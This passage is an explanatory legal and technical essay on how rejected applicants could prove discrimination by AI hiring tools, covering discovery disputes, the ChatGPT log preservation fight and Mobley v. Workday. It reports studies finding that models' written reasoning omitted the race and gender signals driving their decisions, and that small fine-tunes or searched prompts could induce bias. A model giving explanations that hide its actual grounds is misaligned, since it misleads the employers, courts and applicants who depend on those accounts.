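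### The model's own account

An employer may also offer the model's explanation as evidence. Some products prompt the model to give reasons with each score, and some models write out their reasoning before they answer. If that text cites the applicant's lack of management experience, it looks like a record of why she was rejected.

Karvonen and Marks checked such explanations in conditions where they already knew the decisions were biased. They searched the explanations of three commercial models for words about race and gender, had another model review them, and found no mention of either. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which has been trained to reason before answering, in a setting where it favoured Black and female applicants by 10 to 11 points. For 63 résumés, changing the race or gender signal changed the decision, but they found no acknowledgement of this in its written reasoning.

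Some of those 63 changes may have been random, so race or gender did not necessarily decide each one. All the prompts also warned against discrimination, which may have made the models less likely to mention race. But employers would probably include the same warning, so their records could also omit race. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more reliable on hard problems that a model can solve only step by step. A model can reject a résumé without reasoning step by step, and it can find a plausible reason for rejection in almost any résumé.

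A stated reason can still be useful because an analyst can test it. If the stated reason for rejecting an applicant is that she lacked management experience, the analyst can add that experience to her application and run it again. If the model still rejects her, the stated reason was at least incomplete. An explanation that mentions her sex would be striking evidence in her favour, but one that omits it is weak evidence either way.

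Interpretability methods examine the model's internal activity instead of its words. To neutralise race in that activity, Karvonen and Marks moved every application to the midpoint between Black and White applicants:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the model's internal activity, u is the direction in which the groups differ, v·u is the application's position along that direction and b is the midpoint. The edit removed most of the gap in interview rates, which is evidence that the model had been using information about race and gender. But it also lowered one model's score on a general knowledge test from 73.2% to 69.5%, so it affected more than that information.

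Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, added information instead of removing it. They gave Google's Gemma 3 model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or a White applicant. The model treated both groups equally, but its internal activity differed between them. The researchers then pushed that activity further in one direction:

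h′ = h + αμ

where h is the internal activity, μ is the average difference between the groups and α is the strength of the push. This could reverse nearly all the decisions, though much more easily in one direction than in the other. In another model, Qwen2.5, the direction that worked was the opposite one.

A lender should not be liable on this evidence alone. The researchers used strengths from 5 to 40, so they added at least five times the difference that the names themselves had produced. This shows that the model could use race in a mortgage decision, but its approvals were equal without the added difference. The finding is more worrying for anyone who modifies the model. Tripathy and Buckmann could make it consistently biased by fine-tuning fewer than 6,000 parameters in one layer, and an automated search found prompts that disadvantaged Black applicants without asking for bias. A provider's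 test that finds no bias may therefore not hold for a deployer's version.

The methods also cannot yet produce an explanation that a court could understand. Tripathy and Buckmann used sparse autoencoders, which try to break a model's internal activity into separate, recognisable concepts, but could not trace the racial difference to particular concepts. Both kinds of intervention require access to the model's internal activity. Researchers have that access for models with published weights, but for a closed commercial model, the applicant's expert would need the provider's cooperation or a court order.

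## Obtaining models, logs and records as evidence

A rejected applicant who wants an employer's records must explain to a judge why she needs them, but the facts she needs for that explanation are often in the records. Cen and colleagues found what they call a "Catch-22" of this kind in lawsuits over many kinds of automated decision, from teachers' ratings to tenant screening. They call the wider pattern the "privatization of proof", in which a company controls the evidence and can demand a justification that the claimant cannot give without that evidence.

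Their cases come from news reports, a casebook, legal databases and their own knowledge, so they do not show how often this happens. Some claimants also overcome this problem. The two Black homeowners who sued State Farm had a survey of about 800 policyholders, in which white customers were nearly a third more likely to have their claims processed within a month. In 2023 a judge found their complaint plausible and let the case continue. But the first stage of discovery produced about 14,700 pages with no data on individual claims, and it did not establish whether anyone had tested State Farm's software for racial bias.

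### What companies have and claimants lack

Cen and colleagues identify seven kinds of access that AI companies usually have and their opponents lack. Four concern the system: the model, its data, internal documentation, and logs of how people have used it. The other three are expertise, computing power, and software tools for running large tests. Lawyers mostly argue over models and data, but a claimant who obtains both may still be unable to use them.

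In Houston, a school district rated teachers with secret software that analysed their students' test scores. The teachers' expert saw part of the source code (the program's instructions) under a confidentiality order but could not recalculate the ratings. Each rating depended on every other teacher's data, so checking one meant rerunning them all. In Michigan, people accused of unemployment fraud by software wanted an algorithms expert, Christian Sandvig, to testify. The judge excluded him because they had named him only as a rebuttal expert and the defendants had offered little expert opinion to rebut.

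Computing power is less of an obstacle for an applicant whom a general-purpose model ranked. Testing 200 applications under two names each, with 100 runs per version, takes 40,000 requests, which she can buy from many providers. She would still need the employer's prompt, the applications it received and an expert to design the test.

### How companies resist disclosure

Companies can argue that the claimant does not need the evidence because a published description of the method is enough, their own tests already show the system works, or a human made the decision. They can also object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, expose other people's private data or take too much work.

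The longest series of such disputes concerns TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely it is that a DNA mixture includes a particular person's DNA. Cen and colleagues found 24 criminal proceedings in which defendants sought its source code, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California court noted that patents and articles described the method, and it counted the defence expert's understanding of the method against her request.

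A New Jersey court took the opposite view in *State v. Pickett* (2021). TrueAllele's developer or law-enforcement agencies had carried out 35 of the 36 validation studies, and none of this evidence established that the code did what the articles described. The court also had the example of a similar program, FST, where a code audit had found an undocumented step that dropped some of the data and could overstate the evidence against a defendant. That audit was possible only because a judge in an earlier case had ordered FST's code to be disclosed. TrueAllele's developer had offered the defence access on condition that its expert worked under video surveillance, took only handwritten notes and accepted a $1 million penalty for a breach.

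The refusal of disclosure in 21 of 24 cases is weak evidence of how often courts would refuse it to a job applicant. These were criminal cases about DNA software, and the main question in most was whether scientific evidence was reliable enough for a jury to hear. A civil claimant has a broader right to ask for anything relevant and proportionate to the case. She would also learn little from a language model's source code, because the model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights and the prompt. Many judges accepted the developer's own description and tests, and that is more likely to apply to discrimination claims than the refusal rate. All three orders for disclosure were made in more recent cases, so judges may be becoming more sceptical.

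Arguments about cost depend on technical facts that the company knows best. The Michigan agency proposed to open each claimant's record screen by screen, print the pages and scan them. Its opponents said that a single database query would retrieve the same data. The judge could not settle the technical point, but held that the agency could not use its superior knowledge of its own data to obstruct discovery. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, an employment discrimination case about emails on backup tapes, the court compromised by first having a sample restored to estimate what the rest would be worth, then making the claimant pay part of the cost. A judge could similarly order an employer to produce a random sample of its applications and rankings before deciding on the rest.

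A court can only order disclosure of records that exist. CoreLogic, which sold tenant-screening software, recorded race only for applicants who matched a criminal record, so nobody could calculate selection rates by race. In an Idaho case about software that set disability budgets, the claimants won access to the whole formula and then learned that the state had never tested it for accuracy or bias.

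### Replacing one kind of access with another

Cen and colleagues argue that judges have options between full disclosure and none, because different kinds of access can serve the same purpose. A claimant who cannot get a model's weights may be able to rely instead on sending it requests, given enough computing power and good documentation. A company that will not release its data might instead supply a representative sample or run tests that both sides have agreed on.

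They propose a test for judges in three steps:

1. The judge asks whether access would make a difference. The request fails if the claimant can already prove her case, or if she could not prove it even with everything the company has.
2. The judge compares the request with a baseline, the minimum access needed to reproduce the elements of the claim. For a hiring tool, this might be the ability to query it, the employer's prompt and an anonymised sample of applications. The request passes if

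   benefit of request / risk of request ≥ benefit of baseline / risk of baseline

3. The company can offer a substitute that lets the claimant prove the same thing without lowering the ratio. It can even keep its secret and accept an adverse inference, which allows the judge or jury to assume that the missing evidence would have hurt its case.

The second step can favour disclosing evidence the claimant hardly needs, such as the model's weights. Cen and colleagues define the benefit as what she would have to spend to get equivalent access on her own, and the risk as the company's possible loss multiplied by its likelihood. Suppose the baseline would cost her $50,000 to recreate and disclosing it puts $5,000 at risk, a ratio of 10. Training an equivalent model would cost $1 billion, and releasing the weights carries a 1% chance of losing a secret worth $5 billion, so the risk is $50 million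 and the ratio is 20, which favours releasing the weights. Cen and colleagues expect such requests to fail, and they rely on the third step to correct an overestimated benefit. A judge would probably do better to ask how much the evidence would add to the proof.

The idea of substitution is more useful than the formula when a job applicant sues an employer whose model provider is not a party. US courts protect outsiders to a lawsuit from demands for evidence more than they protect parties, and the provider would risk disclosure in a dispute that may not concern it. But the applicant can demand the prompt and the job applications from the employer and buy access to the model like any other customer, an option that a defendant in a TrueAllele case did not have.

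This stops working if the provider has retired the model, or if a software company has fine-tuned a private version that nobody else can query. Claimants can also fail to get records when two companies each direct them to the other, as Workday and its customers did in *Mobley*. The proposed test is meant mainly for disputes during discovery, so it would not help an applicant whose complaint a judge had already dismissed.

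### What must survive to rerun a decision

An expert can rerun a decision only if someone kept everything that influenced it.

| Record | Who is likely to have it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The application as the model received it | Employer or software company | The software may have shortened or reformatted the résumé |
| The full prompt, including instructions that the recruiter could not see | Employer or software company | A company description or a selection rule can create or remove a gap |
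| The exact model version | Provider | A newer version may treat the groups differently |
| Settings such as temperature | Employer or software company | They affect how much the answers vary |
| Other applications in the same request, in order | Employer or software company | An applicant's place in the list can affect her rank |
| The output and the cut-off | Employer or software company | They show what happened to her |
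| What the recruiter saw and did | Employer | It helps to show whether the output affected the decision |

The original output is especially valuable because rerunning the model can estimate how often it would reject an applicant, but cannot show whether it did so on the day in question. The model version that produced the output is also needed, to test how it scores comparable applicants. Without it, an applicant may know that she scored 62 but cannot test whether a man with the same résumé would have scored 70.

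In the United States, companies must preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit. Few rejected applicants complain, and those who do may take months to do so. An employer that deletes its logs every month will usually have destroyed the evidence before it had any duty to keep it, unless a record-keeping law applies. In the Canadian visa case, immigration officials deleted the Chinook spreadsheets every day. The judge said this "may not reflect best practice" but did not order them to stop.

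If a company loses electronic evidence after its duty to preserve it begins, a US judge can order measures to make up for the harm to the other side. The harshest measures, such as telling the jury to presume that the lost evidence was unfavourable to the company, require proof that the company meant to deprive the other side of it. Routine deletion to save storage would not normally meet that standard.

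### The dispute over ChatGPT's logs

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission, and other publishers later joined the litigation. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their work. Nearly a year passed before they learned that OpenAI was not preserving all the logs.

In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, and asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete. OpenAI did not say whether it would do so without an order. In May, she ordered it to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). According to Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including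 deleted chats*, this included outputs sent to paying customers' own software, which OpenAI had normally kept for 30 days.

District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it reasonable to infer that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright. The surviving logs might then understate the infringement. Hiring logs could likewise understate discrimination if recruiters deleted the rankings that looked worst. The parties later agreed that most of the duty to preserve new logs would end in September 2025.

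They also disagreed about which logs OpenAI should hand over. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million, about 0.5% of the total, then proposed to search it and produce only the chats that involved the publishers' works. The National Law Review explains that the judges rejected this because the other chats were relevant to OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. A discrimination claimant would also have reason to ask for a full sample, because if an employer produced only the logs about rejected women, she could not compare them with the logs about men.

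This sample would be of little use to her, however. It covers December 2022 to November 2024 and, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), excludes ChatGPT's business and education versions and customers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models. An employer or a recruitment-software company would probably use one of those excluded channels.

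In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs but postponed a decision on sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In a new motion in July, the News Plaintiffs (2026) alleged that OpenAI had deleted or compressed billions of conversations, some of them deleted after the preservation order, and had hidden for two years that it could search its logs and training data. They said they discovered this only when a judge made an OpenAI witness testify a second time. OpenAI disputes these allegations and replied that the publishers want an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that in early November the publishers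 were still waiting for a ruling on whether the copyright claims could be decided without a trial.

Large publishers needed almost 17 months to get a preservation order. If a provider keeps business customers' outputs for only 30 days, its copy of a ranking will be gone long before a rejected applicant can get such an order. Her lawyer would do better to immediately ask the employer and its software supplier in writing to save their own copies.

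### The cost of proving a less discriminatory alternative

If the employer shows that its ranking is job-related, the claimant has to identify a less discriminatory alternative. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is difficult when the alternative is another AI model. Few claimants can afford the computing power to train a model as good as the employer's. They would also need suitable data, which the company may withhold as a trade secret. The company may also refuse access to its model, so claimants cannot adapt it. Some methods can map the possible alternatives without such access, but they work on simple categories, not on free text or video interviews.

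One proposal for showing that a better model exists, without building it, is to plot the gap between the groups' selection rates against the model's error. The Pareto frontier on this graph is the curve of the best achievable combinations, where nobody can reduce the gap without increasing the error. If the employer's model lies well above this curve, a model with the same error and a smaller gap should be possible.

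The error measure is binary cross-entropy loss. For each person it is

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to what actually happened)

and the model's score is the average. If a model gives a candidate an 80% chance of doing the job well and she does, the loss is 0.22. If she does badly, it is −ln(0.2) = 1.61, so confident mistakes cost the most.

Tracing the curve normally requires training many large models, which costs even more than training one alternative. Cen and colleagues derived a formula for an upper limit on the curve. A claimant can estimate the formula's unknown numbers by training as few as seven small models, then calculate where the curve should lie for a model of the employer's size. Suppose the employer's model has a five-point gap and a loss of 0.40, and the calculated curve reaches 0.40 at a gap of two points. The claimant could then argue that an equally accurate model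 would remove more than half of the disparity.

The claimant would need data to test the models on. The defendant would still have to supply a small sample of its training data and estimates of the model's size and the amount of training data, but this is a smaller request than asking for the whole model. The formula covers only one measure of fairness and one of performance, and Cen and colleagues tested it on synthetic data. It still worked in simulations that violated some of its assumptions, but a court is unlikely to accept it without tests on real hiring data.

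Title VII also requires that the employer refused to adopt the alternative, and a point on the curve is not a specific model that the employer could have adopted. Cen and colleagues suggest that the distance from the curve could indicate how easily the employer would have found a better model. That might persuade a judge that searching for one was worthwhile, but the claimant may still have to name a particular practice.

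The method is better suited to an employer that trained a model on its own hiring records than to one that writes prompts for a general-purpose model, because the provider of a general-purpose model would have to disclose the size and training data of a model built for many other purposes. But the claimant may not need the method. If a plainer prompt or a rival model shrinks the gap, she has an alternative that the employer could adopt the same day.

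It is harder to show that the alternative would choose equally good employees. Mittelstadt describes the same difficulty in lending, where a bank learns whether its borrowers repay but never whether the people it rejected would have. An employer that hired 5 of its 200 applicants doesn't know how the other 195 would have performed. Both sides may therefore have to argue over whether the rankings match the stated job requirements, which are a weaker measure of the employer's needs.

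### What regulators can demand

A regulator can request records without first surviving a motion to dismiss. In the United States, the EEOC can subpoena an employer's records when it investigates a charge of discrimination. Public bodies can also examine far more cases than one claimant could. In the Michigan dispute, the only systematic evidence of the software's error rate came from the state's Auditor General, who reviewed 22,000 cases. A federal appeals court relied on the resulting 93% error rate when it considered whether the state had treated people fairly.

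Article 77 of the EU's AI Act gives equality bodies a right to documents and tests, provided their government has named them as authorities that protect fundamental rights. The right covers "any documentation created or maintained" under the Act that they need for their work. They send requests to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. According to Mittelstadt's 2024 guide, they could expect to receive a recruitment tool's bias test results, descriptions of its training data, the provider's plan for managing risks and reports of harm after release. If the market surveillance authority finds a breach, it can require the company to correct or withdraw the system within 15 working days at most.

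The usefulness of these powers depends on what companies write down. Providers mostly assess their own systems, and they can choose from hundreds of fairness measures. A report might give results for women and for Black applicants but not for Black women. An equality body can request the missing test if it notices the gap. It will often find no assessment by the employer, because the Act requires fundamental rights impact assessments mainly from public bodies, companies that provide public services, and certain lenders and insurers, and exempts most private employers.

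Equality bodies' access to documentation is less certain for general-purpose models. Providers of these models must prepare separate documentation on the model's design, its training data and the methods used to detect bias. The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities handle these documents, and Mittelstadt considered it unclear whether equality bodies could see them. The words "any documentation" support access, but the Act does not clearly set out how to obtain it. His guide predates the 2026 amendments, so an equality body would have to check the current procedure.

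Even with access, an equality body might learn only how the provider looked for stereotypes in the model's answers. It would still have to ask the employer for the prompt and the job applications.

### Testing by outside researchers

Researchers need an account with the provider to test a commercial model, and the provider's terms of service can restrict their tests. The terms commonly forbid bypassing safeguards, and consumer chatbot terms often forbid collecting answers automatically. An ordinary name test need not bypass safeguards, and researchers can comply with the second rule by paying for access designed for automated requests. Researchers who search for prompts that make a model discriminate are at greater risk of losing their accounts.

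Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that fear of suspension or legal action discourages useful research. They propose that AI companies promise not to sue or suspend people who test models in good faith. They also want decisions about access to be more independent of the companies, since a provider that chooses its own testers can leave out its critics.

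US law already gives researchers some protection from prosecution. Sandvig, the expert excluded from the Michigan case, was the lead plaintiff in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), in which researchers planned to test job websites for discrimination with fictitious accounts. A federal judge held that merely breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the main federal computer-fraud statute. The website's operator could still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract. A claimant's expert faces the same risk, because a court order that lets her test an employer's system does not oblige the model's provider to keep her account open.

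## Bringing many claims together: Mobley v. Workday

An applicant who obtains the records she needs still has to pay an expert to analyse them, and one lost interview is rarely worth the fee. In the example of the 200 employers, group B loses about 500 interviews because of the shared model, while 17,000 of the group's applications end in rejection. If one interview in ten leads to a job worth $50,000 to the applicant, each interview is worth $5,000. The total loss is then $2.5 million, but that is only about $147 per rejection. Title VII makes a lawsuit even less attractive because it allows remedies such as back pay in disparate-impact cases, but no compensatory or punitive damages.

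If the applicants sue together, they can split the cost of the expert and combine figures that are too small to prove anything separately. But a loss would bind all of them.

### What a joint claim requires

US federal courts have two main procedures for combining many people's claims. In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. They must show that the group is too large for its members to sue individually, that the members share a common question, that the representatives' claims are typical of the group's, and that they and their lawyers will represent the group adequately. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) instead uses the collective action, which includes only people who join it. *Mobley v. Workday*, the leading US case on AI hiring software, involves both.

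| | Class action | Collective action |
|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | Everyone who fits the definition, often with a right to opt out | Only people who opt in |
| What members must share | A common question, which must outweigh individual ones if the class mainly wants money | A similarity that matters to resolving their claims |
| When the judge examines the evidence | Before certifying the class | Usually after discovery, if the defendant asks to decertify the collective |
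| Use in *Mobley* | Proposed for race, sex, age and disability claims | Preliminarily certified for the federal age claim |

The common question is often the hardest requirement to meet. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), several women tried to sue Wal-Mart over pay and promotions on behalf of about 1.5 million current and former employees. Women held about 70% of the hourly jobs in its stores but only a third of the management jobs. Wal-Mart forbade sex discrimination and left most pay and promotion decisions to local managers. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that the women had no common question, because nothing connected the reasons for millions of separate decisions. Their statistics did not solve this, because a disparity across a region might come from only a few of its stores.

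Companies that use AI can make the same argument. State Farm does so in *Huskey v. State Farm*, the two Black homeowners' lawsuit, by saying that its employees handle insurance claims at their own discretion. If they do, each delay may have its own explanation, and a court would have to examine the delays one by one. State Farm can therefore cite its employees' role both to deny that the software caused the delays and to deny that the customers have enough in common to sue together.

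Human discretion does not rule out a common cause, however. In the hiring experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, participants chose freely, yet as a group they followed moderately biased advice almost exactly. In *Dukes*, the Supreme Court also accepted that an employer that used "a biased testing procedure" could face a class action on behalf of every applicant whom the test might have harmed. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) quotes this passage. An AI ranking is similar to such a test if all the applicants went through the same one. Whether they did is one of the main disputes in *Mobley*.

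### From one applicant to a collective

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, complained to the EEOC in June 2021. According to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025), the agency dismissed his charge in November 2022, and he sued Workday on 21 February 2023 over 80 to 100 job applications. Employers that used Workday's software had rejected him every time. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* that some rejections allegedly came within hours and that his résumé lists Morehouse College, which could indicate his race. A fast rejection suggests automation, but it could also come from a simple employer rule, such as requiring a licence.

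The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but allowed him to amend it, according to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss* (2024). In the amended complaint, he argued that Workday was an agent of the employers that used its software, without claiming that it was his own employer. Judge Rita Lin let that claim proceed in July 2024. He alleged that employers had delegated the traditional hiring function of rejecting applicants to Workday's tools. Lin distinguished this from an employer using a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age. The spreadsheet's supplier would not be liable, because the software only carries out the employer's instructions. Workday's software was allegedly "participating in the decision-making process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

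Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, so the case is about disparate impact. *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that the EEOC had supported Mobley, citing guidance that it later deleted. Lin's ruling that Workday could be liable as an agent of employers matters to other software companies because it gives applicants a way to sue a company that was not the employer they applied to. But the ruling comes from a trial court, so other judges need not follow it, and it assumes that Mobley's description of the software is true.

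In February 2025, Mobley asked to open the age claim to everyone aged 40 or over whom Workday's tools had declined to recommend since September 2020. Lin agreed on 16 May 2025. She found that he had substantially alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's AI recommendation system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants". At this stage she required plausible allegations, not proof, and her decision meant only that eligible people would receive a notice inviting them to join.

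Workday had objected that its tools do not recommend anyone. Lin pointed to the company's website, which advertised AI-driven "job recommendations", and to Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares an application with the job posting and grades the match as strong, good, fair or low. An applicant graded "low" could count as not recommended by Workday. Lin left the parties to work out whether "good" or "fair" would count too.

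Workday also argued that employers can turn its AI features off and that the effects may differ between employers. Lin answered the first point by limiting the collective to people whose applications the AI had processed, where the result either reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection. On the second, she cited a sex-discrimination case against Costco. Some of Costco's regions showed no disparity, but its promotion practices came from the top, so the court accepted national statistics. *Dukes* is different because Wal-Mart's managers had no shared procedure that could explain a disparity. If a shared ranking tool causes a net disparity, some employers can show no gap without defeating the initial case. (The expert would still need to compare applicants within each employer, since simple totals can mislead.)

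Another objection was that applicants differ in their qualifications. In the example of the 200 employers, nobody can tell which 500 of the 17,000 rejections the model caused. Lin's answer partly avoids this problem. To seek an order that stops the practice, an applicant needs to show only that the AI denied her an equal chance to compete and that she intends to apply through Workday again. She does not have to show that she would have got the job. Claims for money may require such individual proof, but the court could deal with them in a later phase.

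Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period and speculated that hundreds of millions of people might be eligible. Lin replied that this estimate ignored the limits on the collective, and that widespread discrimination, if it had happened, was no reason to withhold notice. More than 15,000 people joined. If ten million were eligible, about one in 650 did so. The claimants therefore have a strong reason to want a class action as well, because it would include people who never saw a notice.

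### The delay over evidence

In the summer of 2025, Lin ordered Workday to identify the customers that had enabled its AI features, although the company argued that its products were too different to treat together. She accepted that revealing Workday's general customer list could harm the company, and set a deadline for it to give an administrator a list of employers, according to HR Dive, a trade publication.

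The applicants' lawyers made little use of what they received. Their motion for a class action was due on 16 January 2026, and a week earlier they asked for another six months. They said that Workday's documents were late or incomplete and that they were still waiting for "bias audit documents, data and analysis". Lin's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) describes Workday's evidence that the lawyers had done very little for seven months. They had received a customer list on 7 October but had not subpoenaed any employer for evidence that they acknowledged was central to keeping the collective together. They had apparently left whole volumes of documents unopened for months. They had also asked a magistrate judge to order Workday to produce customer data and bias tests, but never filed the arguments that she requested.

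Lin cancelled the deadline and told the lawyers to explain themselves. She doubted whether they could adequately represent potentially hundreds of millions of people unless they changed their approach or brought in other lawyers. Bloomberg Law reports in *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026) that they disputed the criticism and said the AARP Foundation, part of an organisation for older Americans, was among those in serious discussions about joining them. The lawyers were not responsible for all of the delay, since Workday had not finished producing its documents either and the plan for notifying older applicants was settled only in December 2025. Still, a joint claim concentrates the work in a few law firms, and if they fail to collect the evidence, thousands of people may lose their claims.

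### What the court decided in 2026

On 6 March 2026, Lin ruled that the ADEA's disparate-impact rule protects job applicants and let the age claim continue. Workday had argued against this, citing two federal appeals courts that had held that the rule covers only employees, and Congress's failed attempts to extend it (HR Dive, 2026). A higher court could still side with Workday, which would end the federal age claim however strong the statistical evidence.

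She also dismissed some claims under California law. She dismissed one applicant's disability claim because the complaint did not explain how the software disadvantaged people with physical disabilities. The applicants amended the complaint to allege that the software can reject people because of signs of illness, such as gaps in their employment history, and on 22 June she let most of the amended claims proceed. According to Claims Journal, Lin also held that California's discrimination law can cover applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the lawyers had not followed the correct procedure to add it.

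These rulings allow claims to proceed but do not establish that Workday's software disadvantages anyone. Bussing sums up the March order as "not much, carry on" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. Workday correctly told KEYT that the 2025 order was preliminary and relied on allegations. Lin has not decided whether Workday acted as an agent, whether there is a disparity, what caused it or whether the jobs justify it.

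### Workday's case for separating the claims

On 14 September 2026, the applicants asked Lin to certify the case as a class action. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to decertify the age collective. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a small news site that links to both filings, describes the company's arguments. Bot Mutiny and Columbus' BIN 1230, which relays a Reuters report, both give the hearing date as 9 March 2027, just over four years after Mobley sued.

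Workday denies that its software discriminates. It has said that its tools use only job qualifications and that it tests them rigorously for harm to protected groups. A tool can ignore age and race and still produce a disparate impact, as the diploma requirement in *Griggs* did. Workday's test results would therefore be more useful evidence than its description of the inputs.

In its November filings, Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge separately for each job whether Workday acted as an agent. This resembles State Farm's defence. Lin said earlier that an agent can take part in a decision without making the final choice, but she now has to consider evidence about how employers used the software.

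Workday's best argument against a single class is probably that the case involves several systems. The applicants challenge Candidate Skills Match and two other features: Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. According to Workday, two different companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. A disparity in Spotlight would be weak evidence of one in Fetch. Lin could respond by dividing the class into subclasses, one for each feature, but each subclass would need its own evidence.

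The company also says there is "no evidence" that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people in the collective. Applicants can't see their scores, so they depend on records from Workday and its customers. In 2025, Workday confirmed that it could look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score if the customer agreed, and its contracts allow it to access applicants' data under a court order. If the scores are still missing, it may be because nobody collected them.

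The applicants' statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and at nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence for either side, though Workday presents it as evidence against the applicants. According to the applicants, who cite a Workday witness, people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024, and employers made more than 27 million offers. That is about one offer for every 13 applications, so most people would report rejection or silence even if the software were fair. A more informative test would compare older and younger applicants' success rates at employers that enabled a feature and at employers that did not. Comparing those rates before and after each employer enabled the feature would be better still, because employers that choose AI screening may differ from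 those that do not.

That comparison requires applicants' ages, and Workday says the data from discovery do not include them. It says the applicants' expert therefore did not analyse age, and also declined to give an opinion on causation. If so, this is the most serious weakness in the age claim, because the claimants would have no statistics on the disparity they allege. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could help identify people over 40. An expert could also use them to estimate the disparity, although errors in the estimated ages would tend to make it look smaller. People who worry about age discrimination may also leave the year off their résumés, and some of the claimants sometimes left out signs of their age.

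### Joint claims about a general-purpose model

Lin's reasoning about agents might apply to some providers of general-purpose models. When a recruiter asks a model for "the strongest candidates", the model supplies some of the criteria itself, unlike the spreadsheet in Lin's example. But Workday sells its tools for recruitment, and employers allegedly delegated hiring functions to it. A company that sells access to a model for any purpose may not know that a customer uses it to screen applicants, and courts may be reluctant to treat the company as an agent for a task it never agreed to perform. If the company sold a version of the model for ranking job applicants, it would be in much the same position as Workday.

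It would also be harder to show a unified policy. All the users of one Workday feature share at least some of its design, while employers that use the same general-purpose model may share nothing but the model. An expert could run one matched-input test of the model for all the claimants. But the provider could cite Karvonen and Marks's finding that a company description in the prompt can create a gap to argue that each employer's prompt is a separate practice. The classes in *Mobley* cover six years. A provider might replace its model many times in that period, so a court might also want separate evidence for each version.

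Finding the members of the group would also be hard. Workday can see which customers have enabled its AI features, and it stores the applications. A general-purpose provider receives millions of requests that nobody has labelled as hiring decisions, and it may delete them after a month. Even if it kept them, it might need employers' help to contact the applicants, and it could not tell which of its customers were recruiting.

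A joint claim is more realistic against a company that builds recruitment software on someone else's model. The company knows what its product is for, may use the same hidden instructions for many customers, and can be asked for a customer list, as Workday was. The claim would leave out employers that write their own prompts, but it would not need to cover all 200. If the gap were as large as in the example, nine employers using the same product would together have enough applicants for an 80% chance of detecting it.

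## Changing what must be proved, and by whom

Joining claims spreads the cost of proof but doesn't change the legal test. Legislators, regulators and courts can change that test. In the example of the 200 employers, group B loses about 500 interviews because of a shared model, although nobody at the companies wanted that. Whether anyone is liable depends on what an applicant must prove and on who loses when the evidence is missing.

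| Rule | What it changes for the claimant | What she must still prove |
|---|---|---|
| Intent requirement (Texas's AI law, the new US credit rule) | Adds proof of someone's purpose | That she fared worse because of it |
| Effects test (Title VII, Illinois) | Removes the need to prove a motive | A disparity and the practice that caused it |
| Shifted burden (EU equality law) | Obliges the other side to disprove discrimination once the facts suggest it | Those facts |
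| Presumed causation (the EU's abandoned AI Liability Directive) | Would have linked a company's fault to the AI system's output | The fault, and that the output harmed her |
| Credit-reporting law (*Kistler v. Eightfold*) | Removes disparity, its cause and motive | That her score was a "consumer report" and the company skipped required steps |

### Intent and a model with no stated purpose

Engineers who build a program for one purpose usually choose its inputs, and a claimant can look for evidence of their reasons. If a lender's program uses postcodes, an email may reveal that somebody wanted to avoid Black neighbourhoods. Such evidence seldom exists for a general-purpose model. Its provider trained it on a great deal of text with no particular vacancy in mind, and an employer then asked it for "the strongest candidates". If it marks down applicants whose names are common in group B, the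 provider and the employer can both truthfully say that nobody decided on this. The model's explanations are little help, since the models that Karvonen and Marks tested made biased decisions without mentioning race or gender.

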